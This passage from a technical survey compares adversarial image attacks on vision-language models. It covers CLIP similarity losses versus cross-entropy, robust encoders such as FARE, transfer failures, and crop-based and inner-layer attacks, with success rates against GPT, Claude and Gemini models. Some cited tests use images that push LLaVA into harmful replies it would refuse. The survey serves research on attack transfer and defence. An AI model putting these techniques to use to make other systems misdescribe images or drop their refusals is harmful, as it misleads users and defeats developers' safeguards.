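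AnyAttack compares the two losses only in the last stage of training. Both versions start from the network trained with the contrastive loss, then one continues with it while the other switches to plain cosine similarity. The gain on ViT-B/16 was 10 points with two auxiliary surrogates and under 4 without them. The test again involves choosing from a list, since the score depends on ranking the target's own captions above all the others. For captioning, where the victim model generates its own text, Zhang and colleagues used the cosine loss. They reasoned that retrieval requires finer distinctions between similar items.

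The strongest evidence that negatives help with free-form answers therefore comes from the GPT-4V and VCP-Attack ablations. Xu and colleagues tested UnivIntruder on chat models, using 100 photos, the target "hen" and a budget of 16/255, but they did not repeat the test without negatives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet named only the hen in 52% of its answers and GPT-4o in 16%. GPT-4o named both the hen and the original subject in another 38%, and in 24% it described the hen as an unnatural layer over the original picture. The original subject still appeared in most of GPT-4o's answers, even though the negatives included the name of its class.

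## Why similarity losses were proposed for CLIP surrogates

An attacker who wants GPT-4V to misdescribe a photo could download an open VLM such as LLaVA, minimise the token-level cross-entropy of a target sentence on it, and hope that the image transfers. Zhao and colleagues and Wu and colleagues instead used similarity losses on encoders such as CLIP's. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. A closed victim offers no loss to differentiate.
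2. CLIP has no probability distribution over sentences, so similarity is its natural score.
3. Victims process images with encoders that resemble CLIP's.
4. Cross-entropy through a whole VLM fits the peculiarities of that model's connector and language model, which the victim does not share.

### A closed model returns only text

Wu and colleagues say they use the CLIP attack because they cannot optimise the image with the language model's own loss when every component of an agent is closed.

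Some components are open, however. Wu and colleagues point out that the models that preprocess an agent's inputs often run on the user's side, so they are likely to have open weights. Their attack on the captioner used token-level cross-entropy and depended on access to its weights.

Zhao and colleagues estimate a gradient from queries, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because the estimate needs a score that improves when the answer gets slightly closer to the target. An exact-match score would be zero for nearly every perturbation, and the returned text doesn't show how probable the target sentence was. So even an attacker who can query the model tends to use a similarity score when the probabilities aren't available, as Zhao and colleagues did.

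The premise doesn't rule out using cross-entropy on another model, such as LLaVA, whose loss anyone can differentiate. It is uncertain whether perturbations optimized on LLaVA would transfer to other models, but the same is true of perturbations optimized on CLIP.

### What CLIP can score

CLIP cannot assign a probability to a sentence in isolation, but the softmax form of the contrastive loss is a cross-entropy over a list of descriptions. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method, TeCoA, that uses the same loss without a temperature. The text for an image's correct class is the target, and the texts for all other classes are the negatives.

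Cross-entropy doesn't need a list of candidate texts if a language model is attached to CLIP's encoder, as in LLaVA. The choice of loss therefore depends partly on where the surrogate ends. An attacker can use a similarity loss if the surrogate ends at the encoder's output, or cross-entropy toward a chosen sentence if it also includes the connector and the language model.

Squared distance is an alternative to cosine similarity for comparing embeddings at the encoder's output. Schlarmann and colleagues point out that cosine similarity doesn't change when an embedding is multiplied by a positive number, but VLMs use embeddings without scaling them to length one. Suppose the target embedding has length 10 and the attacked image's embedding points the same way with length 5. Their cosine similarity is 1, but the squared distance between them is 25, and a connector consisting of a single matrix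 would output vectors half as long as intended. Cosine similarity is the natural score for comparing an image with a text because CLIP is trained with it, but it isn't necessarily the best measure of what a VLM will receive.

### Changing only the encoder

The best evidence that attacks depend on the encoder comes from a defence that changed only the encoder. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo both use a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder, but their connectors and language models differ. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the encoder with versions trained to resist perturbations.

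They trained these versions adversarially. For each training image, PGD searches the budget for the perturbation that raises a loss the most, and training then adjusts the encoder's weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image. TeCoA uses its cross-entropy over the classes of ImageNet. FARE, the method that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, uses a distance between embeddings:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{\|z - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|E(z) - E_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

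Here $E$ is the encoder in training, $E_{\text{orig}}$ is the original one, and $z$ is a perturbed copy of the image $x$. A low value means that no perturbation within the budget moves the embedding far from the one CLIP originally gave the clean image. FARE needs no labels or texts. Two passes over ImageNet were enough, and they took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

TeCoA has two weaknesses that FARE avoids. It trains only on texts from the ImageNet list, so it can distort the image's similarity to other texts. It also uses only cosines, so it doesn't constrain the length of the embedding. With both methods trained at a budget of 4/255, CLIP's average classification accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 54.2% with TeCoA and to 61.1% with FARE.

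Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that keeping embeddings close keeps their cosines close. For two image embeddings $a$ and $b$ and any text embedding $v$,

$$|\cos(a,v) - \cos(b,v)| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|a\|}, \frac{2}{\|b\|}\right)\|a-b\|.$$

If two embeddings have length 10 and are a distance of 1 apart, their cosines with any text embedding differ by at most 0.2. The FARE paper states this result for two encoders on the same image, but it holds for any two vectors, including the embeddings of a clean image and its attacked copy. A low FARE loss therefore limits similarity attacks on that encoder for any target text.

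To test the encoders against cross-entropy, they attacked LLaVA with six target sentences on 25 images each. They ran the attack for 10,000 iterations because it was much less successful with 500. They counted an attack as a success only if the output contained the exact target.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Successes at 2/255 | Successes at 4/255 | Caption score on clean images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
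| Original CLIP | 150 of 150 | 150 of 150 | 115.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 0 | 5 | 98.4 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 0 | 3 | 109.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 0 | 0 | 88.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 0 | 0 | 102.4 |

The caption score is CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people.

The result was similar for images optimised to make LLaVA comply with requests it should refuse. At 16/255, LLaVA gave harmful replies to 24 of 40 requests with the original encoder and to 14 or 15 with the encoders trained at 4/255. Without an attack, it gave between 12 and 14 harmful replies. Schlarmann and colleagues call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate the protection.

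In LLaVA, all information about the image passes through the encoder, so any attack on the image must too. The experiment showed that a more robust encoder was enough to stop the attacks, without any change to the language model.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) effectively ran the reverse test by keeping the original CLIP encoder frozen and adversarially training LLaVA's connector and language model. The average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8. Under the strongest attack at 8/255, the model still scored close to zero, so training the other components did not make up for the encoder's vulnerability.

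### The limits of the protection

Malik and colleagues retrained FARE at a budget of 4/255 for the 336-pixel images their LLaVA takes, then ran targeted attacks of 10,000 iterations on 25 photographs with three target captions each. FARE partly resisted the attacks at 4/255, but at 8/255 they were again largely successful.

Attacks at 4/255 succeeded only 2.0% and 3.3% of the time against the encoders that Schlarmann and colleagues trained at 2/255, so testing at twice the training budget can't be the whole explanation. Image size may contribute, because FARE was originally trained on 224-pixel images and a 336-pixel image gives an attacker 2.25 times as many values to adjust. The target captions also differed, and nobody has separated these effects.

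Malik and colleagues blame the requirement that the new encoder stay close to CLIP's original embeddings. This allows it to be swapped in without retraining but, they argue, limits how robust it can become. They built LLaVA models around encoders that were adversarially trained on image–text pairs from the web without that requirement. One of these encoders, which has the same ViT-L/14 architecture as CLIP's, suppressed the targeted attacks even at 8/255. In their strongest untargeted test at that perturbation limit, it averaged a caption score of 41.6, compared with 13.0 for FARE and 1.1 for the original CLIP.

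The encoder therefore matters a great deal, at least in LLaVA, but a similarity loss may not find the perturbations that matter. Schlarmann and colleagues found theirs with cross-entropy through the whole model, and those perturbations may move the encoder's output in directions that have little to do with any text or picture embedding. Zhao and colleagues' picture matching hardly affected LLaVA, even though LLaVA contains a CLIP encoder and their direct queries had a clear effect within the same budget.

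Two encoders can give clean images similar embeddings and still respond very differently to the same perturbation. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo with the original CLIP encoder, then showed them to the same models with robust encoders. The caption scores were about as high as on clean images, even though one of the robust encoders, FARE, is trained to agree with CLIP on clean images. An attacker therefore needs a surrogate that responds to perturbations as the victim does, not just one that embeds clean images similarly.

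### What cross-entropy fits in a VLM

The chain rule shows what two VLMs with the same encoder have in common during an attack. Let $h$ be the encoder's output and $J$ the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the pixels. For any loss computed from $h$,

$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top}\, \nabla_h L.$$

The matrix $J$ belongs to the encoder, so it is the same for both models and both kinds of loss. The losses differ in $\nabla_h L$, the direction in which they want the encoder's output to move. For a cosine with target direction $v$, that direction depends only on the image's embedding and the target's. For cross-entropy in a model with a connector matrix $W$, it is $W^{\top} g$, where $g$ is the gradient that comes back through the language model. (CLIP's final embedding and the features that LLaVA uses come from different points in the encoder, but this doesn't change the argument.)

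Another VLM has its own $W$ and $g$. If the two models' directions were unrelated, they would be almost perpendicular, since random directions in 1,000 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.03. A step that makes the target sentence more likely on one model would then do almost nothing on the other. Developers train real models on similar tasks, so their directions are not unrelated, and the step's effect on the second model depends on how much of the direction they share.

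There is also reason to expect a similarity loss to transfer better, particularly when the target is a picture. Every VLM built on a given encoder has learned to describe the features that encoder produces for ordinary pictures. If an attack gives a photo the features of a Porsche sketch, each of these VLMs should describe a Porsche. Cross-entropy can instead produce features that no ordinary picture has. The attacked model may write the target sentence in response to those features, but nothing in the other models' training would make them do the same.

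Malik and colleagues have some evidence that whole-model attacks move images out of the ordinary region. They added random noise to images before passing them to LLaVA. The features and scores of clean images barely changed. The features of attacked images moved much further, back toward those of the clean originals, and the average cosine between the two rose from 0.53 to 0.71. The noise also raised LLaVA's scores under attack from near zero to levels comparable with robust models. They infer that the attacks place images in unstable positions away from natural ones. They did not repeat the measurement with a similarity attack, which might place images in equally unstable positions.

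### Forty models and almost no transfer

The main evidence that cross-entropy overfits to a VLM comes from Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They studied more than 40 open VLMs, many from the Prismatic family, whose members combine different encoders, language models and training data. For each attack, they used token-level cross-entropy to optimise a single image across a collection of requests that a model should refuse, raising the probability of a fixed target response to each one.

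Attacks on single models succeeded on all 30 models tested, usually within 500 steps. None of the images transferred to any other model in that experiment, even when the models shared an encoder or a language model.

They then optimised images on eight VLMs at once, using three different groups of eight. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, including on requests it had not been optimised for, but failed on every model outside the group. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and reached the same loss. Apparently, the optimiser could easily fit the image to each model separately, so it didn't have to find a perturbation that would work on VLMs in general.

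Schaeffer and colleagues found transfer only between models that were almost identical. They trained four VLMs on overlapping data, using the same CLIP encoder, language model and random starting values for the connector. They attacked the model trained on the least data and had Claude 3 Opus score the replies. The score was about 87.5% on the attacked model, and it rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on the other three.

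Further training of the attacked model also weakened the image's effect. The same image scored about 87.5% after one pass over the training data but about 40% after three, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

The most informative transfer failure came from a difference in how the connector was trained. Some developers train the connector alone before training it with the language model, while others train both together from the start. Schaeffer and colleagues built one model each way from identical starting weights, and an image optimised on one did not transfer to the other. Training the connector alone first in effect gives joint training a different starting connector, so they concluded that how image features enter the language model plays a critical role in transfer. Both procedures, as they describe them, change only the connector and the language model, which is consistent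 with the idea that cross-entropy had fitted the image to those parts.

Attacking eight near-identical models together produced images that transferred strongly to a ninth. They scored close to the maximum, except when the ninth was the model whose connector had been trained alone first. Averaging over slightly different connectors and language models therefore helped, but only when the victim was also nearly identical. An attacker who doesn't know what a closed model contains cannot assemble a group of models that closely match it.

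Schaeffer and colleagues did not try a similarity loss, so these results don't show that one would have transferred. CLIP would also have been poorly suited to their targets, which express agreement to a request and don't describe anything visible. The researchers say that they do not claim transfer attacks are impossible, and that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks.

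### Cross-entropy attacks that did transfer

Schlarmann and colleagues' transfer test seems to contradict the finding that a shared encoder makes no difference. They made adversarial images on LLaVA and OpenFlamingo by raising the cross-entropy of correct captions, with a budget of 4/255, and exchanged the images between the two models:

| Caption score on COCO photographs | OpenFlamingo | LLaVA |
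| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 79.7 | 115.5 |
| Images optimised on the same model | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Images optimised on the other model | 8.3 | 25.5 |

Both attacks went through a complete VLM, and the connectors and language models were different, yet most of the damage carried over.

The likely reason is that these attacks were untargeted. To ruin a caption, a perturbation only has to move the encoder's output far enough from its original value, and many directions work. Two language models can produce different captions from the new features and both be wrong, so the attack succeeds on both. Forcing a specific response requires moving the output in one particular direction, or one of a few, and the right direction depends on each model's connector and language model.

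If this is right, the premise about overfitting holds for targeted attacks but is mostly false for untargeted ones. However, the two experiments also differ in that Schlarmann and colleagues made a separate perturbation for each photograph, while Schaeffer and colleagues needed one image that worked for a collection of requests. A universal image has to meet more conditions on the surrogate, which could make it either more general or more dependent on that model's details.

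### Overfitting with a similarity loss

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that their attacks may also have failed because an image gives the optimiser too much freedom. Their images were 512 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, or 786,432 values. If each can take 256 levels, there are nearly $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible images. A well-known attack that optimises 20 tokens of text has only around $10^{100}$ options, and attacks of that kind did transfer between language models. With so many possible images, the optimiser can find one that works on eight models for a different, unrelated reason on each.

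Even with a perturbation budget of 8/255, each value can still take up to 17 levels, which leaves up to about $10^{970{,}000}$ images.

This explanation does not depend on the type of loss, so it should apply to CLIP as well. Wu and colleagues' better results with perturbations optimised at 180 pixels suggest that it does. A 180-pixel-square image has 97,200 values, about an eighth as many as Schaeffer and colleagues' images.

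Any gain in transfer from using a 180-pixel perturbation may come from losing fine patterns rather than from having fewer values to adjust. When software enlarges the perturbation to the size a CLIP encoder takes, it spreads each value over neighbouring pixels, so the finest patterns disappear. If the surrogates differ mainly in how they respond to fine patterns, removing those patterns would help transfer even with the same number of adjustable values. One could test this by optimising at full size and blurring the perturbation at every step.

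Either way, a similarity loss does not prevent overfitting by itself. The argument for similarity therefore has to rest on the weaker premise that it overfits less than cross-entropy on an otherwise comparable surrogate. Neither Schaeffer and colleagues' data nor Wu and colleagues' data can establish whether that is true.

### Both losses on Bard

In an early study, *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?*, Dong and colleagues (2023) tried both losses in attacks on the image descriptions of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. Wu and colleagues later adapted this approach into the CLIP attack.

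*MirrorCheck* (2024) describes the image embedding attack as one in which the optimiser pushes the adversarial image's embedding away from the original's on several surrogate encoders. The attack uses only the original image as a reference and has no target. The survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) describes the text description attack as one in which the optimiser maximises the log-likelihood of a target sentence, which is equivalent to minimising token-level cross-entropy.

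The project's code repository, *Attack Bard* (2023), lists the results:

| Attack on Bard | Wrong descriptions | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 1% |
| Image embedding | 22% | 5% |
| Text description | 10% | 1% |

The embedding loss did more than twice as well, but this isn't direct support for similarity losses, because the test counted any wrong description as a success and only the embedding loss optimizes for that directly. The sentence loss moves the image toward a particular sentence, and producing that sentence didn't raise its score above that for any other wrong description. An attacker who wanted a chosen answer would need to know how often Bard gave it, which these figures don't show.

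The surrogates probably differed as well. Dong and colleagues write that they attacked "vision encoders or MLLMs" (multimodal large language models, another name for VLMs). An encoder alone can't compute the likelihood of a sentence, so the sentence loss must have run on complete models, while the embedding loss needed only encoders. The 12-point difference could come from the loss, the choice of surrogates, or how well the goal matched the test.

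Success rates varied more between victim models than between the two losses on Bard. Dong and colleagues report 26% on Bing Chat, 45% on GPT-4V and 86% on ERNIE Bot.

### A comparison that would isolate the loss

The experiments behind the argument differ in several respects at once:

| Experiment | Loss | Surrogates | Goal | One image for | Transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Token cross-entropy | One or eight VLMs | Set responses | Many requests | Almost none, except between near-identical models |
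| Schlarmann and colleagues | Token cross-entropy | One VLM | Any bad caption | One photo | Strong with a shared encoder |
| Dong and colleagues | Embedding distance | Several encoders | Any wrong description | One photo | 22% on Bard |
| Dong and colleagues | Token cross-entropy | Probably several VLMs | A sentence, scored as any wrong description | One photo | 10% on Bard |
| Wu and colleagues | CLIP similarity | Four CLIP models | A chosen caption | One photo | 71% on GPT-4V |

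The studies also used different optimisers. Dong and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues, used methods designed to improve transfer from groups of surrogates. Schaeffer and colleagues say that better optimisation might have changed their findings. If so, part of the apparent advantage of similarity losses comes from the optimiser.

A fair test would start with one encoder and a VLM built on it. For each photo, the researcher would choose a target that describes a possible picture, such as "a red chair", because both losses can express it. The test would then compare three attacks with the same budget, image size and optimiser:

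- cosine similarity on the encoder alone;
- cross-entropy over a list of candidate descriptions, also on the encoder alone;
- token-level cross-entropy through the whole VLM.

Comparing the two attacks on the encoder would show whether using a softmax in the loss matters. Comparing them with the third attack would show the effect of including the connector and the language model. Without the list-based attack, an experiment would change both the form of the loss and how much of the model serves as the surrogate, as Dong and colleagues' experiment probably did.

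The victims should include VLMs that share the surrogate's encoder but have different connectors and language models, and others with a different encoder. Prismatic models would suit this because the family varies these parts separately. If cross-entropy overfits mainly to the connector and the language model, the whole-VLM attack should do worse than the other two on victims with the same encoder. If differences between encoders matter more, all three attacks should lose most of their effect when the encoder changes, with little difference between them.

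A fair version of the same test with several surrogates would need to match the number of different encoders, for example by comparing four encoders with four VLMs built on those same encoders. Eight VLMs built on one encoder give an attacker eight language models but only one encoder to generalise from, while Wu and colleagues' four CLIP models give four encoders.

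## Similarity computed on image regions and inner layers

CLIP represents a whole image with one embedding, but a VLM such as LLaVA gives its language model a separate vector for each part of the image. Most CLIP image encoders in these attacks are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the image into square patches and carry one vector, or token, per patch through a stack of layers. The last number in a name such as ViT-B/16 is the patch width in pixels, so ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. An extra token, the CLS token, gathers information from all the patches, and CLIP computes its embedding from the last layer's CLS token.

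A cosine loss on the embedding therefore does not directly constrain the 196 patch tokens. An attack can turn the CLS token toward the target while many patch tokens still encode the original photo. If the victim's language model receives the patch tokens, it may still describe that photo.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, compared several ways of matching an image to a target picture. Matching whole-image embeddings produced the highest similarity to the target but the lowest transfer success on commercial VLMs. They also found that when earlier attacks failed, some of the victim models' answers were vague, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". The share of vague answers ranged from 6% for one attack on GPT-4o to 76% for another on Gemini 2.0. In those cases the perturbation had disturbed the victim's description without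 supplying recognisable content.

### Matching random crops

Their remedy, M-Attack, changes what the encoder sees at each step. It cuts a random crop covering at least half of the attacked image, enlarges it to full size, and compares its embedding with that of a random crop of the target picture:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\cos\big(E_n(C(x_{\text{adv}})),\, E_n(C'(x_{\text{tar}}))\big).$$

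Here $C$ and $C'$ are the two crops, redrawn at every step, and $E_1, \dots, E_N$ are three CLIP image encoders. The loss still compares two embeddings, but each describes only a region of an image. A pattern that works only when the encoder receives the whole image no longer lowers the loss reliably, so the attack has to put target content into many overlapping regions.

With a perturbation budget of 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of 100 images against GPT-4o, 78% against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Matching whole images on a single encoder never succeeded more than 2% of the time. Part of this difference comes from the number of encoders rather than the crops, since M-Attack's success rate fell by about 40 points when it used one encoder instead of three.

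It is less clear that the crops help by supplying local detail. Cropping only the attacked image worked about as well as cropping both, while cropping only the target image failed in most attempts. If the attack mainly gained by picking up details of the target, cropping the target should have mattered more. Rotating or shifting the attacked image also gave decent results, but changing its colours did not. Unlike colour changes, crops, rotations and shifts all move the image's content relative to the surrogate's grid of patches. The crops may therefore help largely by preventing the perturbation from fitting one alignment with that grid. Li and colleagues prefer the explanation that these operations preserve local regions, and their tests fit both explanations.

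### Steadier gradients and extra target pictures

Random crops also make the optimisation erratic. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured M-Attack's gradients at successive steps and found them almost perpendicular. Even with the target fixed, the cosine between the gradients of two crops fell below 0.1 once the crops' overlap dropped below 80% of their combined area. A small shift in the crop puts different pixels into every patch, which changes how the tokens interact throughout the network. ResNet-50, which has no patch grid, had much more consistent gradients.

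The successor, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops at every step. Zhao and colleagues write each crop's gradient as a shared direction $\mu$ plus a part $\xi$ specific to that crop. If the specific parts are uncorrelated, averaging $K$ crops divides their variance by $K$, and the cosine between two such averages is roughly

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2/K},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance for one crop. They measured a cosine of about 0.2 between successive steps of the new attack. By this formula, a value of 0.2 with ten crops corresponds to 0.02 with one, which agrees with the near-zero value for M-Attack. Averaging does not change what the attack is trying to minimise. It only estimates the average loss over crops more accurately.

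The target side of the loss does change. M-Attack-V2 crops the target picture only slightly and adds two photographs retrieved for their similarity to it. With $u$ for the embedding of a crop of the attacked image, $y_0$ for the target picture and $y_1, y_2$ for the retrieved ones, all scaled to length one, the attack maximises

$$\cos(u, y_0) + 0.15\cos(u, y_1) + 0.15\cos(u, y_2) = u \cdot (y_0 + 0.15\,y_1 + 0.15\,y_2).$$

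The extra pictures should reinforce the content all three share and reduce the influence of details found only in the target picture, but at these weights they change the target direction very little. If the embeddings of every pair of the three pictures have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the combined direction has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original target. The gentler crops of the target may matter as much as the extra pictures.

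In the main test, M-Attack-V2 had a higher success rate than M-Attack on GPT-6 Astra (60% versus 40%), GPT-6.1 Sol (61% versus 40%) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (97% versus 85%). Part of the gain could come from the surrogates, because M-Attack-V2 used four CLIP encoders and M-Attack used three. In an ablation on GPT-6 Astra, returning to a single crop lowered success from 68% to 57%, and also removing the auxiliary target pictures lowered it to 49%. The complete attack scored 68% in this ablation but 60% in the main test. On the smaller GPT-6 Luna, it scored 58% in the ablation and 76% in the main test. Because results varied this much between apparently identical settings, effects of a few points mean little.

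M-Attack's results on the two model families also reversed over time, falling from 95% on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra and rising from 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Different language models judged the 2025 and 2026 answers, but that is unlikely to explain changes of more than 50 points in opposite directions.

### Matching sets of patches

FOA-Attack, a 2025 method by Jia, Gao and colleagues, keeps M-Attack's comparison of embeddings and also compares patch tokens from the last layer. Matching the patches is difficult because a dog in the lower left of the target image may appear elsewhere in the attacked image. According to *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), FOA-Attack treats this matching as an optimal transport problem.

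In the standard form of such a problem, each of the $n$ patches of the attacked image carries a weight of $1/n$, and each of the $m$ target patches must receive $1/m$. Moving weight from patch $i$ to target patch $j$ has a cost $c_{ij}$, here 1 minus the cosine of their tokens. The best plan $T$ solves

$$\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\,c_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j T_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \sum_i T_{ij} = \frac{1}{m}.$$

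Suppose each picture has only two patches, and the target shows a dog on the left and a ball on the right:

| Cost | Target's left patch (dog) | Target's right patch (ball) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked image, left patch | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Attacked image, right patch | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Comparing patches in the same position gives an average loss of (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55. Matching each patch to its closest target gives (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25, but both patches match the dog, so nothing pulls the image toward the ball. Optimal transport must use both target patches. The plan with the lowest loss matches the left patch to the ball and the right patch to the dog, which gives (0.6 + 0.3)/2 = 0.45. The gradient then makes one patch more like a ball and the other more like a dog, and an image with two dogs would still have a high loss.

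This should transfer better than matching a summary if the victim also uses patch features, because the target's separate objects all have to appear somewhere. The measured gains are modest. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the same three CLIP encoders, FOA-Attack had an average success rate of 44.0% on ten commercial VLMs, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack. In the 1,000-image test by Zhao and colleagues, FOA-Attack led M-Attack by 36% to 28% on GPT-6 Astra but trailed it by 24% to 32% on GPT-6 Luna. FOA-Attack also adjusts the weights of the surrogates during the attack, so the gains don't measure the effect of transport alone. It is also slower than M-Attack, taking 245 seconds per image against 105 in Wang and colleagues' timing.

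### Inner layers chosen by their gradients

The last layer of a CLIP encoder feeds directly into the comparison of images with texts, and other encoders may have no equivalent. Features from earlier layers may be more widely shared across encoders. A victim model may also use such features directly, as Qwen3-VL does when it sends three levels of its encoder's output to the language model.

PRAF-Attack, which Wang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, adds losses at inner layers to the usual cosine between final embeddings. At each selected layer it compares the CLS token of the attacked image with that of the target picture, and each patch token with the target's token in the same position. It keeps only the 60% of positions where the two are most similar. If $S$ is the set of those positions and $z_p$ the token at position $p$, the patch loss is

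$$L_{\text{patch}} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S}\cos\big(z_p(x_{\text{adv}}),\, z_p(x_{\text{tar}})\big).$$

This takes much less computation than solving a transport problem, but it doesn't require every part of the target to appear. In the two-patch example, keeping half of the positions would retain the left pair, with its cost of 0.2, and drop the right pair, so the attack would strengthen the dog but not the ball. Still, keeping about 60% of the positions worked better than keeping all of them, and keeping the most similar positions worked better than keeping the least similar ones. Forcing unrelated regions to match apparently does more harm than leaving out parts of the target.

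PRAF-Attack computes the pixel gradient of a simple similarity loss at each candidate layer and ranks the layers by the cosine similarity between this gradient and that of the final-embedding loss. It picks the layers ranked first, third and fifth, which avoids neighbouring layers with nearly the same information. The chosen layers should pull the image in a direction compatible with the main loss, but the procedure cannot find a layer that transfers well because it pulls in a new direction. PRAF-Attack repeats the ranking at the start of each stage, but always with the clean image and the original target, so the result should stay the same apart from any random cropping.

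Wang and colleagues removed each part of their attack in turn and tested 100 image pairs on five VLMs. Average success fell from 81.4% to 62.8% without the layer-selection module, to 76.2% without patch filtering, and to 77.6% without a schedule that starts from a coarse version of the target picture. On GPT-5.4, removing layer selection cut success from 69% to 36%. In a separate test on four open VLMs, the inner-layer loss reached 91.8% success with patch tokens alone, 86.8% with CLS tokens alone, and 93.8% with a mixture that gave patch tokens three times the weight of CLS tokens. Patch tokens contribute more than CLS tokens, though both work well on these models, which are easier to attack.

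### Comparing layers across models

O-Attack, which Nie and colleagues published in September 2026, chooses its layers by comparing how models arrange the same pictures. The difficulty is that two layers may have vectors of different lengths and unrelated axes, so a cosine between their vectors would have no meaning. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gets round this by comparing relations between pictures. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the features that two layers give to the same $n$ pictures, one picture per row, after subtracting each layer's average. Then $XX^\top$ is an $n \times n$ table of inner products between pictures, and CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

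$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\|XX^\top\|\,\|YY^\top\|}.$$

If both layers put two dogs close together and a car far away, their tables agree, even if the layers have different numbers of dimensions. Rotating or uniformly scaling one layer's features does not change the value.

Nie and colleagues applied this to the last five layers of two CLIP models and two open VLMs, using 1,000 captioned photographs. Within an encoder, layers near the output had values above 0.9. Between CLIP's image and text encoders, some pairs of earlier layers agreed at least as well as the final pair. The same was true between a large CLIP encoder and the image encoder of InternVL-3.5, a possible victim model. They conclude that an attack using only the last layer ignores other layers with equally transferable content.

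CKA supports this conclusion only indirectly. It subtracts the averages, which removes the modality gap, so a high value between an image layer and a text layer doesn't mean that their vectors lie in the same region. CKA also measures agreement on clean photographs, and two encoders can agree on those but respond very differently to a perturbation, as Schlarmann and colleagues found with their robust encoders.

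For each selected layer $\ell$, O-Attack takes the CLS token and passes it through the encoder's final normalisation and projection, as though the encoder ended at that layer. It compares the resulting vector $u_\ell$ with the target picture's vector $v_\ell$ from the same layer, and with caption embeddings $a$ for the target picture and $b$ for the original. Leaving out the averaging over crops and encoders, the score is

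$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{\ell \in S}\Big[\cos(u_\ell, v_\ell) + \alpha\big(\cos(u_\ell, a) - \cos(u_\ell, b)\big)\Big],$$

where $S$ is now the set of late layers and $\alpha$ weights the text. The loss has no patch tokens, so O-Attack takes local information only from random crops.

The attack also penalises variation in the scores across encoders and crops. Scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 have the same average as three scores of 0.6, but their variance is 0.06 instead of zero. The penalty favours a perturbation that works moderately well on all encoders and crops over one that works very well on a single encoder. O-Attack also uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the encoders at each step, so the perturbation cannot depend on one exact set of features.

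| Version | Average success on six commercial VLMs |
| --- | --- |
| M-Attack | 39.7% |
| O-Attack without text, late layers or dropout | 59.8% |
| With text only | 60.7% |
| With text and late image layers | 71.2% |
| With late image layers and dropout | 64.2% |
| Complete O-Attack | 81.4% |

About 20 points of the improvement over M-Attack come before the attack uses any inner layers or text. The likely causes are the ten crops per step, the variance penalty and a different optimiser. Late image layers add 10.5 points when text is already included. Text adds less than one point by itself but 17 when late layers and dropout are included. The partial versions all have whole-number success rates on each victim model, which suggests they were tested on 100 images. The figures for M-Attack and the complete attack come from the 1,000-image test, so the gains from the last steps may partly reflect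 the change of images.

### Results with the same surrogates

Many published comparisons give each attack its own set of surrogates, so a better score may come from better surrogates. The tests below hold the surrogates fixed. The mixed set consists of three CLIP encoders, DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small open VLM. MPCAttack, another 2026 method, introduced this combination and compares only last-layer features.

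| Shared surrogates | Attacks | GPT victim | Claude victim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three CLIP encoders | M-Attack → FOA-Attack | 29.1% → 35.0% (GPT-5.4) | 42.8% → 50.2% (Claude 4.6) |
| Three CLIP encoders | M-Attack → O-Attack | 29.1% → 77.2% (GPT-5.4) | 42.8% → 81.6% (Claude 4.6) |
| Four CLIP encoders | M-Attack-V2 → O-Attack | 46.5% → 82.0% (GPT-5.4) | 76.4% → 83.0% (Claude 4.6) |
| Mixed set | MPCAttack → PRAF-Attack | 38.3% → 60.8% (GPT-5.4) | 67.1% → 69.2% (Claude 4.6) |
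| Mixed set | MPCAttack → M-Attack-V2 | 48% → 74% (GPT-6 Astra) | 98% → 98% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) |

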